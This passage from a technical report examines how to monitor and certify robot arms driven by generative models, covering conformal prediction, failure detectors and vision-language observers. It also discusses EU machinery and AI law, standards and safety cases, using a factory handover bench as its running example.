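The method works because a new case from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when its score joins the other 99. In 95 of those places, its score is no higher than the threshold, and the correct step is on the shortlist. The guarantee is therefore

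P(correct step is on the shortlist) ≥ 1 − ε

and it holds however poor the planner's probabilities are. A bad planner just produces longer shortlists and more questions.

This probability is an average over cases. If the shortlist misses the correct step in 1 per cent of day-shift cases and 41 per cent of night-shift cases, and a tenth of the cases occur at night, the average is 5 per cent and the guarantee holds, even though the robot is unreliable at night. The probability is also an average over all the calibration sets that the engineer might have collected. If each set contains 99 cases, about one set in a hundred would lead to a real error rate above 11 per cent.

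New cases also have to resemble the calibration cases. If the factory hires workers who phrase their requests differently, or installs new model weights without collecting new scores, the guarantee no longer holds, and this can't be detected from the calculation itself.

Finally, the number of cases limits how low the target can be. With 99 cases and a target of half a per cent, k is 100, but there is no hundredth score, so the robot would have to shortlist every step and ask every time. The smallest useful target is 1/(n + 1), so a target of one in a million needs 999,999 cases, or about 2,500 shifts of 400 handovers. Conformal prediction avoids assumptions about the model, but for very rare errors it needs about as much data as plain testing.

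### A planner that asks for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to language-model planning in a system called KnowNo. The planner writes four possible next steps, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the planner then answers a multiple-choice question about which is right. The scores come from the probabilities it gives to the letters A to E. For a task with several steps, the score comes from the correct step to which the planner gave the lowest probability, so that the guarantee covers the whole task. To allow for unlucky calibration sets, the researchers used 400 cases and a threshold strict enough for 99 per cent of such sets to meet the target.

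In an office kitchen, a mobile robot received requests such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when one bowl was plastic and the other metal. KnowNo produced a correct plan in 87 per cent of trials, against a target of 85 per cent and 62 per cent for a planner that never asked for help. The robot completed only 76 per cent of the tasks, because KnowNo's guarantee covers the choice of step, not the movement that follows.

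It also asked for help in 67 per cent of the trials. The 13 per cent of plans that were wrong could all have come from the 33 per cent of trials in which it did not ask, which would mean it was wrong in 39 per cent of the trials it handled alone. Conformal prediction does not separately limit this error rate, which is the one that matters to a person standing next to a robot arm acting without help.

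When the researchers replaced the planner with GPT-3.5, which tended to prefer options D and E regardless of their content, the plans still met the target, but the robot would have asked a person for help in 86 per cent of cases. This assumes that the person answers correctly. A worker who has to answer hundreds of questions a shift may start to agree without reading them, and Sinha and colleagues warn that robots that defer too often can overwhelm their operators.

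Later work applies the idea to VLAs. Chen (2025), in *An Uncertainty-Guided and Failure-Aware Vision-Language-Action Model Control Framework for Robotics*, applies conformal prediction to the VLA's actions and reports that this anticipates failures better and reduces catastrophic errors, without retraining the VLA. Other papers try to make the VLA's confidence match its success rate. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* proposes combining the confidence from several prompts and adjusting it separately for each part of the action. In *CalVLA* (2026), the VLA learns its confidence from the outcomes of tasks and needs no separate detector.

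Confidence that matches the success rate is useful, but it isn't enough for a monitor. A policy that succeeds in 70 per cent of runs and reports 70 per cent confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but the robot can't use that confidence to decide when to stop because it is the same whether the run will succeed or fail.

According to *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026), the model's uncertainty can stay low for most of a failing run and spike only briefly near the start of the failure. If the uncertainty is 0.1 for 195 steps and 0.9 for five, the average is only 0.12, so a monitor that uses the average will probably miss the spike. The paper proposes using the highest value within a sliding window instead.

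### Reading the VLA's internal features

Flow-based VLAs produce no token probabilities. They also have no built-in way to express confidence, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026). Gu and colleagues' detector, also called SAFE, instead uses the VLA's internal features, which are the numbers in its last layer, just before the model turns them into actions. A small network converts these features into a failure score at each step, in under a millisecond. One version adds up the scores during the run, so repeated signs of trouble eventually trigger an alarm.

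The researchers trained this network on successful and failed runs, labelled only by how each run ended. It scored 78 per cent on simulated tasks it had not seen in training, measured on the same scale as the sampling measures. The researchers also collected 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks with a real arm. The network scored 87 per cent on familiar real-arm tasks but only 64 per cent on new ones, although no other method did better.

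Suppose that the failure scores of successful and failed runs follow two bell curves of equal width, and that engineers accept false alarms in 5 per cent of successful runs. A detector rated at 64 per cent would then catch about 13 per cent of failures, and one rated at 78 per cent would catch about 29 per cent. Gu and colleagues plot the detection rate for a range of thresholds, because a stricter limit on false alarms means more missed failures.

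The researchers set the alarm threshold by conformal prediction, using successful runs on the familiar tasks. On new tasks, the detector exceeded its false-alarm target on three of the five benchmarks. The researchers attribute this to differences between the calibration tasks and the new ones, and the guarantee depends on the two being similar. Even when they are, the guarantee covers only false alarms. It doesn't limit how many failures the detector misses, because the calibration includes no failed runs.

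SAFE often gave early warnings. With one VLA in simulation, it flagged 40 per cent of failures after the first step, when the arm had hardly moved, probably because it recognised starting scenes that this VLA handles badly. Some alarms also came before the moment at which people watching the recordings would have taken over. But many of the failures they watched were missed grasps or arms that froze, and they often waited a few seconds to be sure that the robot was stuck. Being faster than these viewers is therefore weak evidence that SAFE would give enough warning to protect a hand in the arm's path.

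A deeper problem is that the training labels record only whether the task succeeded. In SafeVLA-Bench, many successful runs broke a safety rule. A detector trained like SAFE would count all of those runs as successes and learn not to raise an alarm. To protect a worker, it would need training runs labelled by what happened to the worker, including dangerous runs that nobody should stage with a real person.

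### A second model as a lookout

A separate observer doesn't depend on the policy's own features. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, November 2026) tested three general-purpose vision-language models as observers, without training them for the job. The models were given 34,912 frames recorded by mobile robots moving among people and obstacles, and classified each moment as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. The correct labels were based mostly on distance. In one set of recordings, for example, anything closer than 0.5 metres was labelled unsafe.

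No version of the observer recognised more than 1.06 per cent of the unsafe frames, possibly because the camera image blurs or the obstacle fills the view at the moment of near-contact. Farooq and colleagues therefore counted a "potentially unsafe" verdict before the event as an early warning. A warning of any of the 86 unsafe events counted as usable if it left the robot enough time to stop and no more than five seconds to spare.

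| Setup | Usable | Too early | Too late | No warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL, last two frames | 19 | 49 | 11 | 7 |
| InternVL, last six frames | 18 | 51 | 15 | 2 |
| Qwen, last six frames plus motion and laser data | 15 | 51 | 12 | 8 |

InternVL with six frames gave some warning before 98 per cent of the events, but a monitor that warned all the time would reach 100 per cent. Only 21 per cent of InternVL's warnings were usable. An early warning still protects people if the robot stops and waits, but the robot would then spend much of its time waiting. Even if we count every early warning as a success, no setup gave enough time in more than 69 of the 86 events.

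The study does not report false warnings per hour, but one setup shows the trade-off between false warnings and missed hazards. Qwen with 32 camera frames misjudged about 8 per cent of safe frames, recognised 31 per cent of potentially unsafe ones, and missed every unsafe one.

### How much warning does the bench arm need?

Farooq and colleagues calculate the necessary warning time as

T = reaction time + speed / braking rate + margin

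The bench arm reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes from one metre per second in 0.3 seconds, so it needs 0.4 seconds of warning plus a margin. A worker walks 0.64 metres in 0.4 seconds. Most of the usable warnings in the study would probably have come early enough for such an arm to stop, but each monitor adds a delay.

SAFE gets new features only when the VLA runs. If the arm carries out 0.8 seconds of commands between runs and the VLA needs 0.1 seconds to compute, a worker who steps forward just after an image is taken goes unnoticed for up to 0.9 seconds. Stopping takes another 0.4 seconds, and in those 1.3 seconds the worker walks about 2.1 metres. The protective distance at the bench is only 1.09 metres, which assumes a sensor that reacts in 0.1 seconds. Drawing ten samples instead of one would add 0.05 to 0.12 seconds, in which the worker would walk another 8 to 19 centimetres.

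These monitors are therefore better suited to failures that develop over seconds, such as a slipping grip or a search for the wrong part, than to sudden movements by a person.

### Continue, pause or switch

An uncertainty gate turns a monitor's output into a decision. Farooq and colleagues describe a 2026 design by Ghaleb and others in which a calibrated estimate of failure risk determines whether a VLA continues, pauses or gives way to a fallback controller. If the estimate is calibrated, about one in ten of the handovers that the monitor rates at 10 per cent risk will go wrong.

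Suppose the bench policy starts an early crossing in 12 of the 400 handovers in a shift, and a gate catches 80 per cent of these with false alarms in 5 per cent of the rest. This is generous compared with SAFE's results on new tasks. The gate would catch about ten crossings, miss two or three and interrupt 19 harmless handovers. If every alarm meant a half-minute restart, the gate would lose more time than it saved. If each alarm only slowed the arm for two seconds, the 29 alarms would take about a minute and prevent nearly five minutes of protective stops.

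The gate depends on the accuracy of the risk estimate. With camera images alone, InternVL's confidence tended to be higher when it was wrong than when it was right, at almost every history length that Farooq and colleagues tested. A gate based on this confidence would tend to let the arm continue when it should stop. Qwen's confidence was more informative, but it produced fewer usable warnings.

A gate also cannot react to a hazard that does not raise the model's uncertainty. For example, a policy may show no uncertainty about handing over a housing that is hot. Sinha and colleagues think uncertainty alone is unlikely to capture every dangerous situation. They also ask what counts as an unfamiliar situation for a model trained on internet data, since nobody can inspect all of that data.

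### Predicting the worker

Generative predictors of human motion have the same problems, and it is more tempting to rely on them. If a predictor predicts with high confidence that the worker will stand still, the software could remove the 0.64 metres that the protective distance allows for walking, and the arm could keep moving until it was 0.45 metres from the worker.

If the worker then steps forward at 1.6 metres per second, they meet the arm after about 0.18 seconds. The arm has just begun to brake and is still moving at roughly 0.74 metres per second, above the limit of 0.58 metres per second for contact with the chest in the earlier example.

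Agreement between a predictor's samples offers little protection against missing a person's sudden step. If the predictor gives such a step a probability of 2 per cent, a set of 20 sampled futures will not include one about two times in three. If the training data contained no sudden steps, the predictor may never generate one.

Conformal prediction can turn the predictor's past errors into a margin. An engineer records 99 approaches and, for each one, notes the largest gap between the worker's predicted and actual position during the next 0.4 seconds. If the 95th smallest of these gaps is 0.25 metres, that figure could replace the 0.64 metres, and the protective distance would shrink to 0.70 metres. The engineer uses the largest gap because separate margins for four moments, each with a 5 per cent error rate, would allow a total error rate of up to 20 per cent. Ren and colleagues note that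 earlier conformal methods for planning around moving people or vehicles were too cautious, needed extra calibration data, or gave guarantees that held only on average at each moment.

Even with the right score, the worker would leave the predicted area in about 20 of 400 handovers. Not all of these would end in contact, but PL d allows less than one dangerous failure in 50 million handovers. Calibrating a conformal margin to that target would take about 50 million recorded approaches, or a million hours of work.

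The recordings could also go out of date as soon as somebody uses them to set a shorter distance between the arm and people. They show how people move around an arm that stays farther away, and people may flinch, lean back or reach sooner when it comes closer.

Khan and colleagues propose a design that avoids most of this. Generative models predict and adapt, while deterministic controllers enforce the hard limits regardless of the prediction. At the bench, the predictor could slow the arm early or choose a path away from the worker, but it could never shorten the protective distance. A wrong prediction would then delay the work instead of causing an injury. The factory would lose the shorter distance, which seemed to be the predictor's largest benefit.

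### Can a monitor carry a safety function?

The bench policy starts about 1.5 early crossings an hour. If a monitor were the only protection and caught 80 per cent of them, it would miss 0.3 an hour. Even if only one missed crossing in a thousand put somebody in danger, the rate of dangerous crossings would be 300 times the limit for PL d. If every crossing were dangerous, the monitor could miss at most one in 1.5 million and still meet that limit. By the zero-failure bound, testers would have to see it catch about 4.5 million in a row to show this.

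SAFE would also tend to fail when the VLA does, because it reads the VLA's own features. If the image encoder doesn't register the worker, SAFE is unlikely to detect the problem. None of the monitors described here comes near the reliability of a rated function, and conformal prediction can't provide that reliability without as much data as direct testing would need, which is impractical to collect. A monitor can reduce how often the arm needs its protective stop, but the scanner and brakes must still be good enough to protect the worker without the monitor.

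A monitor can also reveal changes that a scanner would never register. Suppose it normally raises 20 alarms in 400 handovers and one day raises 40. If the handovers are independent, such a jump would almost never happen by chance. Perhaps somebody has moved a lamp, or the foundry has changed the housing. The integrator can then stop using the policy and recalibrate or retest it, even if no single alarm that day was a reliable sign of failure.

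## Can such a robot be certified under present law and standards?

Under existing rules, an integrator can certify the bench with a generative model moving the robot arm, as long as a scanner and brakes protect the worker whatever the model does. If the model itself has to protect the worker, European law provides a procedure, but assessors have no agreed measure of how much evidence is enough.

### Which job does the model have?

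A task model only chooses the arm's movements, while a protective model performs a safety function, such as recognising the worker and stopping the arm. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, defines a safety function as one that carries out a protective measure and could increase the risk if it failed. By this definition, a motion predictor performs a safety function if it shortens the protective distance, but not if it only slows the arm early while a scanner enforces the full distance.

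The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of a vision system that detects people in a robot cell and triggers a stop. The system performs a safety function if its purpose is to prevent injury, and the provider determines that purpose through the instructions, technical documents and sales material. The same failure detector could therefore perform a safety function if sold to protect workers, but be a productivity tool if sold to reduce downtime.

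Relabelling has limits, however. The guidelines interpret the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act also counts a component as a safety component if its malfunction endangers people. In the European Commission's example, software that times the closing of lift doors may be meant to improve efficiency, but it can injure a passenger if it malfunctions.

| | Task model | Protective model |
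|---|---|---|
| If the model makes a dangerous mistake | A separate safety function stops the arm | Nothing else may stop it |
| Evidence that the worker is protected | Stopping tests, contact measurements and the PFH of the separate safety functions | A failure rate for the model as well as for its sensors and hardware |
| Evidence about the model | It cannot bypass the safety functions, and other measures control hazards such as hot or sharp parts | Its requirements, training data, test results and behaviour in unfamiliar conditions |
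| Assessor under EU law | Usually the manufacturer | A notified body, if the model counts as self-evolving |

### The procedure in the Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Under both laws, manufacturers assess most machinery themselves. Annex I of the new regulation lists the exceptions, and products in Part A always need assessment by a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state. Part A includes both safety components and systems built into machines that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions".

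The European Union gives the manufacturer of such a product three options. A notified body can examine the design, after which the manufacturer makes sure that every copy matches it. The notified body can instead approve and monitor the manufacturer's whole quality system, or it can examine each unit individually, which might suit a one-off installation such as the bench. When the learned system is built into a machine, the notified body assesses only that system. An integrator who buys a learned camera system with its own certificate does not need a second assessment just to install it.

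In the recitals, which explain the reasons for a law, the European Union justifies third-party assessment by citing the "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity" of these systems. The list does not include randomness, and the legislators were worried about much the same properties that make a large deterministic network hard to certify.

Part B of the annex includes ordinary laser scanners and safety controllers. Their manufacturers may assess them without a notified body if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the EU has officially recognised, so products that follow it are presumed to comply with the law. The bench arm itself is in neither part of the annex. If it uses a task model and a conventional scanner, its integrator can sign the declaration of conformity even if no outside assessor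 has examined the model.

The integrator still has to meet the safety requirements in Annex III, including that errors in the logic of a control system must not lead to hazardous situations. A rated protective stop can satisfy that requirement for early crossings, but not for a hot housing or a sharp edge turned towards the worker's palm. For self-evolving machinery designed to work with some autonomy, the European Union also requires the control system to keep the machinery within its "defined task and movement space". Rated limits on the arm's joints can enforce the movement space for any motion the policy might sample. The task is harder to define if the worker can ask for anything in ordinary speech.

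Two requirements are relevant when a robot surprises workers with a rare change of route. Manufacturers must take account of the psychological stress of working with a machine, and self-evolving machinery must, where relevant, communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they understand. A diffusion policy computes each action chunk before the arm carries it out, so a lamp could show whether the arm will next pass the parts bin on the left or on the right, though with chunks of 0.8 seconds the warning would be short.

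If the state of the art makes an objective in Annex III unattainable, the manufacturer has to come as close to it as possible. This clause might help a manufacturer whose task model occasionally causes the robot to drop a part. It would be a poor defence for a protective model that failed to detect people, since a scanner can detect them more reliably.

### Does a frozen model evolve?

The Machinery Regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour. A model that retrains itself every night clearly qualifies, but experts disagree about whether a model with frozen weights and randomly sampled outputs does too.

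The wording favours a narrow reading that excludes frozen models, because to evolve is to change over time and sampling doesn't change the model. The European Union requires risk assessments to cover an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour during its lifecycle, and the rules for control systems mention a "learning phase". Both phrases fit machines that keep changing after sale. According to the recitals, third-party assessment should not apply to software "incapable of learning or evolving", which includes a frozen model.

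Intertek's *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* (2025) argues for a broader reading, under which pre-trained models may count as self-evolving if they behave adaptively in operation. The narrow reading would exempt most learned safety functions, because most machine-learning models finish their training before anyone installs them. Intertek, a testing and certification company, has a commercial interest in the broader reading because it sells assessments, but the legal text offers some support for it. To be exempt, software must also be "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", and nobody programs a trained network in the usual sense. A trained network is also just as opaque and dependent on data whether or not its weights are frozen.

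The narrow reading fits the rule's wording better, though the broad one fits the reasons for the rule. Neither reading depends on whether the model samples, so a frozen person detector that draws random numbers would need the same kind of assessment as one that doesn't.

The boundary is less clear when the planner has memory. Suppose a language-model planner stores the worker's corrections and rereads them before each new plan. Its weights are frozen, but its behaviour changes as the corrections accumulate. That looks like partially self-evolving behaviour even on the narrow reading, though third-party assessment is mandatory only if the planner performs a safety function.

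Official guidance has not settled the question. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) noted a "wide variety of positions" on AI safety functions among the experts drafting the European Commission's guide. By October 2026 the group had still not fully approved the relevant draft, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. On 5 November an expert group approved four chapters on other topics. The guide will not be binding in any case, as officials confirmed in the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026).

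A manufacturer with a frozen protective model would be wise to seek a notified body's assessment anyway. The assessment is an unnecessary expense if the narrow reading is right, but under the broad reading a manufacturer who skipped it has sold machines without a mandatory certificate.

### Why machinery left the AI Act's direct rules

Machinery with high-risk AI was due to come under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) changed this in July 2026 by moving machinery to a different section of the AI Act's list of product laws. For products in that section, the Act still determines which AI systems are high-risk, but its requirements for those systems no longer apply directly.

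Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers granted by Parliament and the Council. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's own rules for high-risk AI in products start to apply. They must reflect the AI Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

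The European Union's stated reason is that the two laws overlap. According to the recital, machinery has specific characteristics, and a single set of sectoral rules would be simpler for manufacturers. The level of protection is supposed to remain consistent with the AI Act.

Workers have grounds to object, because the list omits one protection. Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system in the workplace. That article no longer applies to AI in machinery, and the delegated acts do not have to reflect it. They could hardly do so, since Annex III covers how manufacturers design and build machines, not what employers tell their staff. The EU's 1989 framework directive on safety at work partly makes up for the loss, because it already requires employers to consult workers about new technology. That duty is more general,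 though, and applies whether or not the system is classified as high-risk.

If the European Commission misses the 2028 date, or if Parliament or the Council vetoes a delegated act, the AI Act's requirements will not apply in the meantime, leaving only the machine-learning provisions already in the Machinery Regulation.

The change affects a protective model far more than a task model. An AI system is high-risk under this part of the AI Act only if it is a safety component or a product in its own right and machinery law requires third-party assessment. The draft guidelines treat everything in Annex I of the Machinery Regulation as meeting the second condition, including products that manufacturers may assess themselves. A task model in an arm outside Annex I doesn't meet it, so a small network that stops the arm can be high-risk while the large model that swings the arm past a worker is not.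 This is reasonable for collisions, because the worker depends on the stop. But no separate function protects workers from hot parts or tangled cords, and there the classification leaves out the task model, which causes the danger.

The AI Act's coming accuracy requirement will suit stochastic models better than a demand for perfect behaviour would. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare, so the provider of a learned person detector could declare how often it misses somebody. The article sets no figure for this level, so a notified body would still have to decide whether the declared rate was low enough for a worker beside the robot.

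### When do new weights need a new assessment?

An update to a machine triggers a new conformity assessment if it is a substantial modification, which the European Union defines narrowly. The manufacturer must not have foreseen or planned the change, and the change must create a new hazard or increase a risk. It must also require either added guards or protective devices that involve altering the existing safety control system, or further measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Anyone who makes such a modification takes on a manufacturer's legal duties, except private users who modify their own machines.

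| Change at the bench | Likely consequence |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer installs planned weights for the task model, within limits that the risk assessment covered | No substantial modification |
| The factory loads other weights, the arm starts to reach over the fixture, and the safety controller needs a second scanner | Substantial modification, so the factory becomes the manufacturer |
| The factory loads other weights, the arm drops more housings, and retraining would cure it | Greater risk, but apparently no substantial modification |
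| The manufacturer changes the weights of a protective model that a notified body has examined | The notified body must approve the change if it could affect conformity |

The third row shows a gap in the definition of substantial modification, which is based on engineers responding to new dangers by adding guards. A learned policy can become more dangerous in ways that no guard would fix. Workplace law then still obliges the factory to keep its equipment safe, but nobody has to repeat the conformity assessment. In April 2026, the editorial group reported "slow progress" on its guidance about substantial modifications.

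The European Union expects a manufacturer's risk assessment to cover software updates that the manufacturer foresees at the time of sale. A manufacturer can foresee that new weights will arrive every month, but not how the arm will move with them. It can still set limits that hold for every version. For the robot at the bench, it could specify in the risk assessment that any weights are acceptable as long as the scanner, brakes and joint limits remain unchanged and each new version passes a fixed series of handover tests. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already accepts a similar arrangement for medical devices that use machine learning, in which the developer describes future changes and their tests in advance.

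This works for a task model with a separate safety layer, but a protective model has no such layer, so each new version of it needs its own evidence.

The Machinery Regulation also requires records that would help investigators. Machines must log the versions of safety software installed after the sale, and manufacturers must make it possible to keep these logs for five years. For self-evolving systems with software-based safety functions, data on safety-related decisions must remain available for one year. The regulation doesn't mention random seeds, which engineers need to replay a sampled decision.

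### Standards for AI in safety functions

Standards usually turn a legal requirement into something an engineer can test, but this work is incomplete for AI in machinery. By April 2026, the European standards bodies and their consultants had nearly finished reviewing about 670 machinery standards for use under the new regulation. The European Commission expected to restrict recognition of some because they do not cover new requirements, including those on AI safety. Certificates issued under the old directive remain valid until they expire, but a product with new AI obligations may need a supplementary certificate covering only those obligations.

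Until machinery has its own harmonised standards for high-risk AI, the European Union lets manufacturers use those written for the AI Act, with the same presumption of conformity. Those standards are also late, which is one reason legislators postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules.

At international level, ISO and IEC published the technical report TR 5469, on functional safety and AI systems, in January 2024. It contains advice and no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

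- Class I covers technology that engineers can develop and check with existing functional-safety standards.
- Class II covers technology for which those standards are not enough, but for which additional methods can demonstrate the necessary properties.
- Class III covers technology for which no known set of methods is sufficient.

These classes depend on whether engineers can demonstrate the required properties, not on whether the outputs are random. Storing a diffusion policy's starting noise would not, by itself, move the policy out of Class III. A network that takes laser scanner inputs and is small enough to verify formally would more plausibly qualify for Class II.

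The report also grades AI by how closely it is connected to the safety function, and notes that a component outside the safety function can still affect it by changing how often the machine needs it. Suppose a safety-rated boundary runs across the middle of the bench and stops the arm if the gripper crosses. A scripted arm would almost never reach the boundary, but the diffusion policy described earlier would reach it about 1.5 times an hour. If the boundary relied on the periodic tests of a Category 2 architecture, its stop circuit would need a hundred tests for every crossing, or 150 an hour. New weights that doubled the crossing rate would raise this to 300, so a change to the task model could undermine the boundary's rating even if the model had no connection to its wiring.

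In 2025 ISO and IEC were drafting a successor, TS 22440, in three parts: requirements, guidance and worked examples. The requirements would give assessors something to check. But in the EU only harmonised standards and the EU's own common specifications create a presumption of conformity, so following a technical specification does not create one.

The United States adopted the new edition of ISO 10218 in 2025 as ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025. Like ISO 10218, it sets no performance level for the task program, so a sampled task model is treated the same way under the standard as in Europe. US law differs from European law in that OSHA, the federal workplace regulator, has no standard specific to robots and relies mainly on employers' general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards. American integrators therefore follow R15.06 largely because customers, insurers and courts treat it as good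 practice.

In 2025, an ISO working group was drafting ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively, such as humanoids. The draft addresses the problem that these robots can fall when their power is cut. Developers have to solve this problem before a stop function separate from the generative task model can protect people from a humanoid.

### An argument in place of a checklist

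Where no standard provides a checklist, developers can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They start with a claim, such as "The moving arm will not injure a worker at this bench". They then divide it into smaller claims, explain why these together establish the original claim, and support each of the smallest claims with evidence such as a test report or a calculation.

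An assessor uses a checklist to check whether the manufacturer has done what a committee considered necessary for that type of machine. This works well for machines the committee had in mind. In a safety case, the manufacturer must explain why the evidence is sufficient for this particular machine, which makes safety cases suitable for novel designs but harder to judge.

Compliance with harmonised standards is voluntary in the European Union. A manufacturer may use other technical solutions if it demonstrates in the technical file that they meet the safety requirements. A safety case can provide that demonstration, although European law does not name it as a method. It does not replace assessment by a notified body where the law requires one.

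The University of York has published two methods for building such arguments. AMLAS, from 2021, covers a single machine-learning component. Its six stages would apply as follows to a learned detector that stops the bench arm.

1. The developers define the detector's role and take over its safety requirement from the analysis of the whole system, such as "detect a worker before they come within 1.09 metres".
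2. They translate this into requirements for the model, including how often it may miss a person and under what lighting.
3. They show that the training and test data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, with workers who lean, crouch or wear reflective gloves.
4. They justify the choice of model and how they trained it.
5. They verify the model on data that its developers did not use, and examine the cases it gets wrong.
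6. They show that it still meets the requirements on the real computer with the real camera, and decide what the arm does when it fails.

A sampled detector fits this structure fairly easily, because its requirement can be a rate and its tests can repeat each image with fresh noise. A task model fits less well, because York developed AMLAS around supervised learning, where each training example has a right answer, such as "person" or "no person". A handover has many acceptable movements, and the demonstrations don't identify the unacceptable ones.

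SACE, from 2022, applies to the whole autonomous system in its surroundings. It begins with the operating context and the hazardous situations that could arise in it, then derives a safe way of operating and safety requirements, and checks the design against them. One stage covers what happens when the system leaves its intended context. At the bench, this could happen when the foundry redesigns a housing or someone who doesn't know the job visits. SACE produces the safety requirement that AMLAS takes as its starting point.

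### Part of a safety case for the bench

Suppose the bench uses a diffusion policy as its task model and has a rated scanner and brakes. Part of its safety case might look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The arm stands still before a worker can reach it | Stopping tests at full speed and load, a protective distance of 1.09 m, and a PFH calculation for the scanner, controller and brakes | A worker may move faster than 1.6 m/s |
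| 2. Claim 1 holds for every movement the policy proposes | A design review showing that the policy cannot alter the stop circuit, and tests with random and extreme commands | The review may overlook a connection |
| 3. The arm cannot hide the worker from the scanner | Tests with a housing held at the edges of the permitted space | Larger parts need new tests |
| 4. The part itself does not injure the worker | Inspection for burrs, a temperature sensor in the tray, and a gripper that holds the housing only one way round | Hazards that nobody listed |
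| 5. The arm rarely drops a housing during a handover | 2,995 handovers without a drop, which support a limit of 0.1 per cent | Valid only for these weights and this task |
| 6. A rare change of route does not startle workers into an injury | A small trial with experienced workers | Too few rare routes to observe |

Claim 2 makes the argument about collisions independent of the policy's randomness. The engineers support it by examining connections and sending commands worse than any the policy would produce. Claim 5 still depends on that randomness because no separate device prevents a drop. Its evidence is statistical, and the engineers have to collect it again after each update.

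Claim 6 is the weakest. If the arm takes the other route once in 10,000 handovers, a trial of 400 handovers will most likely not include that change. The experimenters could trigger the change deliberately, but workers who know they are in an experiment may pay more attention than usual. An integrator might prefer to restrict the policy to one route and delete the claim.

Suppose the integrator lets a learned motion predictor shorten the protective distance from 1.09 to 0.70 metres, as in the earlier example. The predictor then becomes a protective model, and Claim 1 depends on a new claim, that workers almost never leave the area the predictor allows for. The 99 recorded approaches provide far less evidence for this than PL d would need. Writing the argument down shows a reviewer exactly where evidence is missing, but the safety case can't honestly be completed without that evidence.

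### Combining weak methods

None of the usual methods covers the interaction between a worker and a robot well enough by itself. In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2020) used a model checker, simulated tests, and tests with people and a real robot to examine how a robot hands objects to a person during a joint assembly job.

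The methods have different weaknesses. A model checker explores every path through a model, but the model reduces the person to a few states. A simulator includes geometry and sensor readings but tries only a sample of the possible handovers. Experiments involve real people, but few are run, and staging dangerous handovers would be unethical.

The researchers stated the same requirements in a form suited to each method and compared the results. When two methods gave different results, they looked for the cause, revised the model, the simulator or the wording of the requirement, and ran the checks again. They call the approach corroborative because each method is also used to check the others.

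At the bench, for example, the model checker might prove that the arm never lets go before the worker has grasped the housing. In the physical trial, the arm drops the housing in one of every 200 handovers because the gripper's sensor registers a sleeve brushing against it as a grasp. The engineers add a sensor error of 0.5 per cent to the model and rerun the model checker to find out which other requirements depended on a perfect sensor, which the trial alone would not have shown.

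The benefit of combining verification methods depends on how different they are. If each of three methods misses a certain fault 30 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all three miss it in only 2.7 per cent of cases (0.3³). But if all three are based on the assumption that the worker approaches from the front, they will all miss the danger to somebody who reaches in from the side. Littlewood and Strigini warned that similar programs can fail together, and the same applies to verification methods.

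A diffusion policy makes it harder to combine model checking, simulation and experiments. The model checker has to allow any movement within the safety limits, so its results apply to the safety layer, and only simulation and experiments provide evidence about the policy itself. Engineers can therefore no longer check all three methods against one another on questions such as whether the arm lets go at the right moment.

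### Bias and doubt in safety cases

The safety researcher Nancy Leveson objects to safety cases because people who set out to argue that a machine is safe tend to find reasons why it is. The loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 supports her objection. The aircraft had a recently completed safety case, but leaking fuel caught fire and all fourteen people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the type had flown successfully for thirty years.

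This bias could easily arise during testing. After 10,000 handovers without an injury, a team that wants to ship its robot may treat the remaining tests as a formality. Leveson recommends looking for ways the system could be unsafe. A safety case can include this search by requiring its writers to record each serious reason to doubt a claim, known as a defeater, and the evidence that answers it. One defeater for claim 1 would be that a worker can lean over the scanner's beam with their feet outside the protective distance. Training a virtual worker to cause collisions, as Huck and colleagues did, can also produce defeaters, because the software is rewarded for each accident and not for showing that the robot is safe. Independent reviewers help too, provided that the manufacturer can't choose a more agreeable one.

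The other objection is that a safety case ends in a judgement without a number. Two assessors can read the same argument and disagree about whether it is convincing, and the document gives no way to tell who is right. Putting numbers on confidence soon becomes difficult. If the bench argument needs five claims and an assessor is 95 per cent confident in each, their confidence that all five are true could be as low as 75 per cent.

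Doubt about the argument can also outweigh the failure rate it is meant to support. Suppose an assessor is 99 per cent sure that a learned detector misses at most one approach in a million. If nothing is known about the remaining 1 per cent, the detector might then miss every approach, and the assessor's probability of a miss on the next approach could be as high as

0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01

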